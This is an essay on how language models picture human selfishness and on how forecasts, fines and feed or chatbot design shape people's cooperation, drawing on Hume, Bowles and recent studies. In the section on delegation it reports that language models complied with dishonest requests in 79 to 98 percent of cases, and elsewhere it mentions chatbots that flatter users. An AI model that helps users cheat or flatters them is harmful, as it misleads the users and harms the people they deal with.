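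Training a model to be an assistant seems to make it worse at predicting how people behave. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted each response. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions given further training, known as post-training. Models trained to follow instructions did worse than their base models by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and models trained to reason did worse by 0.14. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the loss from instruction training grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Telling the models a participant's age, nationality and education made almost no difference.

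These effects are small, and they don't show whether a model is morally better or worse than people. A model may fit people badly because its choices are kinder than theirs, or because it makes fewer logical mistakes. The loss of fit is also avoidable. After researchers fine-tuned a model on human choices, its predictions of people's behavior improved by 0.28 standard deviations in experiments it hadn't seen.

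A language model may make the same choices as people for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had twelve models choose between standard and premium products. Like people, the models chose the premium product more often when the description presented the purchase as a treat rather than a routine errand. According to the theory the researchers tested, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Both changes appeared in only 26 percent of the combinations of model and description. A shop that used such a model to forecast sales could therefore misjudge the effect of raising prices, even if its forecasts were accurate at current prices.

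### Letting a model act for someone else

A model's own generosity may matter little when it acts on someone else's orders. Affonso cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025), who found that delegating to AI increased dishonest behaviour. Language models complied with requests to be dishonest in 79 to 98 percent of cases, compared with 42 percent for human agents.

If 100 people ask a human agent to cheat for them, 42 get what they asked for, compared with between 79 and 98 if the agent is a language model. Switching to models roughly doubles cheating without anyone becoming more selfish, because human agents' scruples no longer prevent some of it. An employer who wants an honest workforce therefore has to consider what its software will refuse to do as well as how its staff behave.

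People don't seem to excuse selfish decisions made by a language model. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate eleven ways of dividing £10 with a stranger. Half read that a person had made the decision, and half read that a person had left it to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus for matching the most common rating, so their answers reflect what they thought others would approve of.

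An equal split got the highest rating in both groups. But people rated eight of the eleven divisions as less appropriate when they came from a model, and the difference was larger for stingy divisions than for generous ones. They rated even the equal split about 0.2 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. That suggests they objected partly to the delegation itself, since an equal split isn't selfish.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They were no more critical of a model that rejected an offer on someone's behalf than of a person who did so. They also thought it more acceptable to reject a generous offer if it came from a model. People may feel they owe less courtesy to someone who uses a model to make offers, which would make cooperation harder even when the offers are fair.

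### How a model's bias could reach people

A language model's view of people affects their behavior most directly through the advice it gives. In one of Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, both players get 75 points if they cooperate and 30 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 80 and the cooperator gets 20. Half of the people who moved second cooperated after the first mover cooperated, and 4 percent cooperated after a defection. A first mover can therefore expect 47.5 points from cooperating and 32 from defecting, so even a selfish one should cooperate. But if a chatbot persuades her that nobody ever cooperates, she expects 20 points from cooperating and 30 from defecting, so she defects. On average, she loses 15.5 points and the other player loses about 48, which gives him a reason to think worse of people too.

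Parts of this route have evidence. Forecasts from o3-mini and o4-mini were this pessimistic, and the experiments with flattering chatbots show that a model's comments can change what people intend to do. But none of these studies gave players a model's forecast and then measured whether they cooperated. Advice from GPT-4o would be more likely to harm people by making them too trusting, since it predicted that about twice as many people would repay cooperation as actually did.

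People can also change their behaviour because they are dealing with a model. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes experiments by Dvorak and colleagues in which people were less prosocial in several two-player games when they knew the other player was GPT. Yet *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that people in a public goods game contributed almost as much in groups labelled as including an AI as in groups without that label. Their contributions also differed little whether the bot in the group always contributed, matched others or contributed nothing.

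The two results may be compatible. People in the public goods game saw only the group's total contribution, so they couldn't tell what the bot was doing or punish it, whereas in a two-player game the partner's identity is hard to ignore. Neither result shows that people who get used to treating machines selfishly go on to treat other people that way, which would matter most.

Models could also influence people more slowly, through research. Suppose a city tests a new fine on simulated residents before introducing it to real ones. If the simulated residents behave like GPT-4o, the city will expect far more goodwill than it gets. If they behave like o3-mini, it will see no goodwill to protect and may choose strict penalties. There is good evidence that models misjudge people in both directions, and some evidence that badly designed penalties weaken social preferences. In this example, it is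 still hypothetical that officials would choose a policy because of a simulation.

The feedback loop would be complete if people's changed behaviour then appeared in the text and ratings used to train later models. This would be hard to detect. Cooperation rose or fell by almost 50 percentage points within a few generations of models from the same company, so developers' changes could easily hide a slow drift caused by users. To isolate the users' effect, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on what people wrote before taking a model's advice and one on what they wrote afterwards.

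## Which picture of people to design for

If a model of people partly shapes them, its accuracy may not be enough reason to use it. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton drew this conclusion about social science. As Lowe recounts, they argued that if several theories could each be self-fulfilling, scholars can help create a more humane and just world by choosing between them. Felin and Foss replied that science is an attempt to understand reality, and that scholars who stop choosing theories for their truth have no clear standard left.

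But writing rules is a different job from studying behaviour. The Scottish philosopher David Hume recognized this in 1741, when he advised lawmakers to design for a kind of person he didn't think was typical.

### Hume's knaves

Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should assume every man is "a knave" who cares only about his own interest. He found it "somewhat strange" that a maxim could be true in politics and "false in fact", and he offered two explanations. The first is that people behave worse in groups than alone, because a man who cheats for his party can count on its approval. The second is that majority voting magnifies selfishness, because in a chamber of 100, 51 members who follow their own interest get their way as completely as 100 would.

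The best defence of the maxim doesn't require most people to be selfish. Conditional cooperators stop cooperating when they see others take advantage of them, so a few exploiters can ruin an arrangement that nearly everyone wants to keep. A rule that restrains those few protects the others' willingness to cooperate.

But Hume's main example depends on honest people. The House of Commons controlled the king's money and could have used that control to take all his powers. Hume thought it held back because the crown could give members well-paid offices, which gave many of them a private interest in protecting the crown. But he expected this to work only with help from "the honest and disinterested part of the house". If every member had been a knave, the crown would have had to buy a majority.

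Samuel Bowles, who surveyed the crowding-out experiments with Polanía-Reyes, answers Hume in the book *The Moral Economy*. A review in Boston Review quotes Bowles's reply that "a constitution for knaves may produce knaves" and may also make good people act as if they were bad. Bowles wants lawmakers to keep incentives but combine them with appeals to public spirit, as the city of Bogotá did during a drought. It urged people to save water as a civic duty, gave prizes to those who saved most and imposed modest penalties on the worst wasters.

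### A canal with a hundred farmers

Whether Hume or Bowles gives better advice depends on how many people are selfish and how much goodwill a rule destroys. Suppose 100 farmers share an irrigation canal and clear it by hand. A public-spirited farmer does 10 hours of clearing a year without any rule, and a selfish one does none. The village could introduce a fine just large enough to make a selfish farmer do 6 hours. If a share s of the farmers are selfish, and the fine makes each of the others do c hours less, it increases the total when

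6s > c(1 − s), or s > c/(6 + c)

The public-spirited farmers also have to do 6 hours to avoid the fine, so c can't be more than 4.

| Selfish farmers | Hours without a fine | Hours with a fine, mild crowding out (c = 1) | Hours with a fine, severe crowding out (c = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 870 | 600 |
| 30 | 700 | 810 | 600 |
| 50 | 500 | 750 | 600 |

With mild crowding out, the fine is worth having if more than about 14 farmers are selfish. With severe crowding out, it is worth having only if more than 40 are. A village with 10 selfish farmers should therefore follow Bowles and do without the fine, while a village with 50 should follow Hume and impose it. A village with 30 needs to know how its public-spirited farmers will react to the fine before it can choose.

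The table overstates the case for Bowles by assuming that public-spirited farmers keep working however many of their neighbours do nothing. Suppose instead that ten of them stop once they see 10 idle neighbours, ten more stop once they see 20, and so on. Then 10 selfish farmers are enough to end all clearing within ten years. A fine would preserve at least 600 hours of clearing, so Hume would be right even though nine in ten farmers started out public-spirited. Cooperation broke down in much this way among the Colombian villagers who had rejected a fine.

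The table also overstates the case for Hume's maxim, because it assumes that the fine doesn't change the number of selfish farmers. Suppose a village with 10 selfish farmers introduces the fine, crowding out is mild, and a generation later 50 farmers are selfish. The total has fallen from 870 hours to 750. An official who considers abolishing the fine calculates that the village would get only 500 hours without it, so she is right to keep it. But the village got 900 hours before it introduced the fine. In this case Hume's maxim has become good advice only because people followed it. So far there is little evidence that fines change people this deeply, though the results for the Chilean pupils suggest that competition for university places can.

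The village might avoid the choice by changing how it makes the rule. It could fine only farmers who miss the clearing two years running, or let the farmers vote on the fine. Bowles notes that people resent controls less when their peers impose them, especially after a discussion and a vote. The reviewer in Boston Review complains that he makes too little of this. In Bowles's book a wise lawmaker devises the right mix of incentives and appeals, and citizens respond to it, but they rarely argue, protest or govern. The reviewer would rather see institutions such as worker cooperatives, whose members make their own rules, and cites research on Peruvian farmers who contributed more to their communities where they owned land jointly. Communities with and without joint ownership may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. The complaint applies more strongly to AI companies,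 whose users have almost no say in how a feed ranks posts or how a chatbot gives advice.

### Correcting for a forecast's effects or judging it by them

A forecaster who knows that a forecast will influence people has a harder decision than someone setting a fine, because a fine is openly meant to change behaviour, while a forecast is supposed to tell people what will happen. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi described two approaches in 2023, which Fybish and Susnjak summarize. On the "mitigation" view, the forecaster should model how people will react and correct the forecast for it. On the "appraisal" view, a forecast's good effects can count in its favour. Khosrowi was not satisfied with either view.

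Suppose an epidemic will put 900 people in hospital if nobody hears a forecast, and that people's caution prevents one admission for every two in the forecast. A forecaster who ignores this publishes 900, and 450 people go to hospital. To correct for the reaction, she has to find a number x that comes true after people have heard it:

x = 900 − x/2, so x = 600

Mitigation favours the forecast of 600, which is exactly right. The appraisal view gives some support to the forecast of 900, which is wrong by half but keeps 150 more people out of hospital.

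Covid-19 made this a practical question. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White, Khosrowi and Frisch, 2021) argues that an epidemic model can succeed by changing the course of the epidemic as well as by predicting it. The paper compares such a model to a doctor who warns a patient about heart trouble. If the patient then takes up exercise and lives, we don't think less of the doctor.

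Ortmann's *Performative Paternalism* (2025) collects the objections to this view. Caution also does harm, for example through closed schools and lost wages. A forecaster who prefers 900 to 600 has decided that avoiding 150 admissions is worth that harm, and the philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard say that this decision belongs to the public. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* similarly argues that predictions chosen for their consequences express a view of what ought to happen.

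On the appraisal view, a false forecast can also be the best one. If admissions were all that mattered, the best forecast would be 1,800, because people would then take enough care to prevent every admission. For selfishness, the tempting false forecast is a comforting one, such as an announcement that nearly everybody cooperates. Either forecast works only on people who believe the forecaster is trying to tell them the truth, so it manipulates them. It would also stop working once they noticed that the forecasts were always wrong.

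White and colleagues share some of these worries. According to Ortmann, they would judge a model by its effects only afterwards, and would not let scientists choose a model for the effects they expect it to have. He replies that scientists who foresee an effect can hardly pretend that they don't. His reply applies even more clearly to a company that retrains a system every month, because it can already see last month's effects when it builds the next version.

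Mitigation doesn't avoid value judgements either. By publishing 600 instead of 900, the forecaster accepts 150 more admissions for the sake of accuracy. She may also lack the data to predict how people will react, and they may react to the corrected forecast in ways she didn't foresee. Khosrowi suggests modellers should make the same choices whatever outcome they hope for. Ortmann thinks this would require them to ignore foreseeable harm. Khosrowi's suggestion still seems a useful check on bias, because a modeller can ask whether she would defend the same assumption if it led to the opposite policy.

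A version of mitigation may suit courts, where software estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, in *Making a Murderer*, argue that such tools should predict only behaviour that doesn't depend on the prediction. For example, a high score might keep a man in custody, and he might then lose his job and become more likely to steal. The tool shouldn't count that extra risk against him. The extra risk may be hard to separate out, because many of the people in the training data will have been scored too.

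Influence is less troubling when everybody knows about it. Van Basshuysen (2023), in *Austinian model evaluation*, defends changing the world as a proper purpose for some models, using market design as his example. An economist who designs an auction for a government uses a model of bidders to shape how they bid. Ortmann sees no deceit in this, since the government asked for it and the bidders know somebody wrote the rules.

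### A hopeful falsehood and a choice between two truths

Whether an announcement that 90 percent of people will cooperate is true depends on the audience. In the earlier group of 100, which had 80 conditional cooperators, a forecast of either 10 or 90 percent would come true if announced, so a platform could publish the higher one without deceiving anyone.

Now suppose that 80 of the 100 always defect and only 20 are conditional cooperators. The same forecast leads those 20 to cooperate, but about four in five of their partners defect. Each of the 20 expected to earn 9 points by cooperating, but they earn about 2 on average, when defecting would have earned them about 5.6. The hopeful forecast is false in this case, and it harms the people most willing to cooperate.

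Góis and colleagues make the same distinction. They rule out deliberately wrong predictions as unethical, but point out that different predictions can be equally correct if each brings about the outcome it predicts. A forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between two such predictions. If she chooses the more hopeful one, people can still object that she is imposing her values, but the objection applies equally if she chooses the gloomier one.

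Ortmann takes this argument further with an example from climate policy. The philosopher Matthew Kopec worried that scientists who describe climate change as a "tragedy of the commons", in which each country gains by polluting no matter what the others do, may persuade governments that cutting emissions is pointless. Ortmann argues that if a model already has such an effect, scientists influence governments whether they keep using it, replace it or say nothing. He concludes that some paternalism is unavoidable and therefore justified.

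The first half of that conclusion is more convincing than the second. Scientists who can't avoid influencing people can still tell them about it. Ortmann doubts that the summary of an international climate report has room for such an explanation, but a sentence or two would be enough. He also relies on Kopec's argument that the model affects governments in this way, but offers no measurements of the effect.

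A platform can't tell from its accuracy record which kind of group it faces because, as King and Mertens observe, self-fulfilling prophecies produce no error signal. To find out, it has to vary its forecasts or ask people what they would do if most others cooperated.

It could also publish both possibilities and let people decide, though even a conditional statement can influence them. Ortmann imagines an economist who correctly says that a bank will fail if 10 percent of its customers withdraw their money. If she repeats this often enough on television, customers may become so nervous that 5 percent is enough for the bank to fail.

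In *Performative Power in Science*, Philippe van Basshuysen is more concerned about forecasts whose influence exceeds their merit than about influence itself. A forecast's power depends on how many people it reaches, whether they believe it and how much it matters to their decisions. A newspaper columnist who thinks everybody is selfish will persuade some readers, while others read different columnists. A single chatbot that gives the same opinion to hundreds of millions of people has much more power, even if its evidence is no better. Van Basshuysen would break up such concentrations of power, even if the competing forecasts had more influence in total. Breaking them up helps only if the competing forecasts draw on different evidence.

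### Alternatives to learning from choices

AI companies in effect choose a picture of people when they decide what a system should learn from, though they seldom publish forecasts of how selfish people are. A feed that learns from clicks will encourage different behaviour in the same users than one that learns from their considered opinions.

One alternative is to ask people for considered judgements. On Sunday, a platform could ask a user which of the week's posts she was glad to have seen, and train its ranking to predict her answers. The timing of the question matters. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated flattering advice highly just after they received it. If the chatbot asked a month later, someone who still wasn't speaking to her sister might rate the same advice lower. But few people answer such questions, and those who do may be unusual. Reflection doesn't always make people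 kinder, either. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets users said they wanted, it contained about as many attacks on the other political side as Twitter's ranking did.

Designers can also penalize a system for pushing people's tastes away from where they would otherwise have drifted, as Carroll and colleagues did. In simplified form, the system maximizes

engagement − λ × shift in preferences

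where λ sets how much the shift matters. Suppose one feed earns 5 points of engagement and shifts users by 3, while another earns 4 and doesn't shift them at all. With λ at 0.2 the first feed wins by 4.4 to 4, and with λ at 0.5 the second wins by 4 to 3.5. Someone has to choose λ, and also has to decide what counts as an undisturbed user. The penalty is blind to direction as well. It would discourage a feed from making a selfish user more generous just as strongly as it would discourage the reverse.

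A third option is to rank posts by whether people who usually disagree with each other both approve of them. Suppose 90 percent of one party's supporters and 10 percent of the other's like an insulting post, while 45 percent of each like a post about repairing a local bridge. The insult has the higher average, 50 percent against 45. If the platform instead ranks posts by their approval in the less enthusiastic group, the bridge post ranks higher, with 45 percent against 10. This removes much of the reward for attacking the other side. But if both parties despise a third group, such as an unpopular minority, the method would promote posts that attack it. It would also give a low rank to a true report that embarrasses one side. The results depend on how the platform divides its users, and dividing them by party wouldn't reduce the reward for attacks between landlords and tenants.

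The most ambitious proposal replaces preferences as the target of alignment. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a ranking of options leaves out the values and reasons behind it. They would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general assistant, and negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. People already hold one another to standards like these when they expect an accountant to serve her client but to refuse to falsify his accounts, however strongly he prefers it.

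This would help in the case of the chatbot user who wanted an excuse not to help a friend move house, because people in the friend's position would have a say in what assistants may do. They might agree that an assistant can help someone decline politely but shouldn't invent an illness as the excuse.

But the people who negotiate may not agree, or may leave out those with the least power. Existing roles also may not prevent selfishness. A manager who accepts Friedman's view of the job may hold down wages out of duty, and an AI system built to be a good manager by that standard might do the same.

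### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave and why. In the January 2026 version, the company warns that technology often feeds people's impulses and harms their longer-term interests. It wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not out of compulsion. Claude should not flatter users or encourage them to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Anthropic also tells it to avoid moralizing and paternalism.

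OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company lists five values, including human agency and care. Models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value.

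Both companies therefore reject the simplest form of revealed preference, in which whatever keeps people coming back must be good for them. But Anthropic appeals to what a user would endorse on reflection, which a model has to guess, while OpenAI starts from what she asks for, which the model can read but which may be an impulse. Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Monday to end their conversations by eleven, and on Tuesday at midnight asks it to carry on. Her latest instruction is clear. The word "ordinarily" may allow a model to give weight to the earlier one, but it then has to judge which of the two she would endorse on reflection.

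These documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. Whether the models behave that way depends on training, and training on users' ratings can reinforce the flattery that Anthropic wants Claude to avoid. The companies also need people to keep using their products. An outsider could check whether this need conflicts with the companies' stated intentions by comparing how a model's flattery and its users' return visits change from one version to the next.

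### The case for leaving preferences alone

Many people would rather have a feed that gives them what they click on than one that tries to improve them. Ortmann defines paternalism as making decisions for other people's good without their consent, and a company that adjusts its users' generosity without telling them fits that definition well. An adult who enjoys arguing about football at midnight may know exactly what she is doing. If a company can overrule her choices whenever it thinks she would want something else on reflection, it can do as it likes by adopting a convenient theory of what she would want.

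It's also unclear who should decide what counts as prosocial. Sellers who cooperate on prices help one another at their customers' expense. A platform that pushes down outrage will calm some pointless quarrels but also hide posts by people angry about a real injustice. Broad ideals don't settle such cases. Ruan would judge systems by how much they help people and communities flourish, instead of by revealed preference. Most readers would accept some of the values in Ruan's theory, such as health and security, but it also includes a "collective expansion of consciousness", which many people wouldn't want their feed designed to promote.

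These reasons count strongly against steering people towards somebody's ideal, but less strongly for keeping a system that learns from clicks, because that system steers people too. If a feed shows a user more insults because she clicked on one, the company is influencing her preferences. It can't avoid this entirely, but it can reduce its influence without deciding how generous she ought to be, for instance by letting her see posts in chronological order or set her own limits.

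Consent also removes much of the objection to more active help. Someone who asks an app to remind her to call her mother has chosen the influence, as a patient does when he asks a doctor for advice. A group can do the same by voting, as the farmers did with their fine. Consent is less useful where one person's choice affects others. A user may agree to a chatbot that always takes her side, but that may also affect her sister, who hasn't agreed to it.

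### From facts about people to values for AI

Even if researchers knew exactly how selfish people are, companies would still have to decide how their AI systems should behave. The Llama model that Zhang and colleagues studied gave away more than people do, so it would poorly predict how a city's residents share money. But if an employer asks the model to divide a bonus between two workers who did the same job, the human average is irrelevant, because it reflects how people share their own money, not what the workers deserve.

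The argument for publishing the more hopeful of two true forecasts moves from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step, a habit Hume noticed in writers on morality in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. The 80 conditional cooperators would rather cooperate if most others did. To conclude that a platform should help them, we must also accept that it should help people reach outcomes they would all prefer. Companies that wanted to fix prices would also rather cooperate if most others did, but a platform that cared about their customers would publish the gloomy forecast or none.

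A company that has chosen its values still needs facts to act on them. If it wants workers to help each other, it needs to know whether automated ratings discourage helping. If it wants to protect generous users, it needs to know how many others will exploit them. An AI agent can also expect people to behave badly without behaving badly itself. It might ask a stranger for payment in advance because it expects them to cheat, yet deliver everything it promised.

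Matching human behaviour also doesn't make an AI system acceptable. If a developer retrained a model to go along with dishonest requests exactly as often as the human agents in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, the model would still help with 42 of every 100 attempts to cheat.
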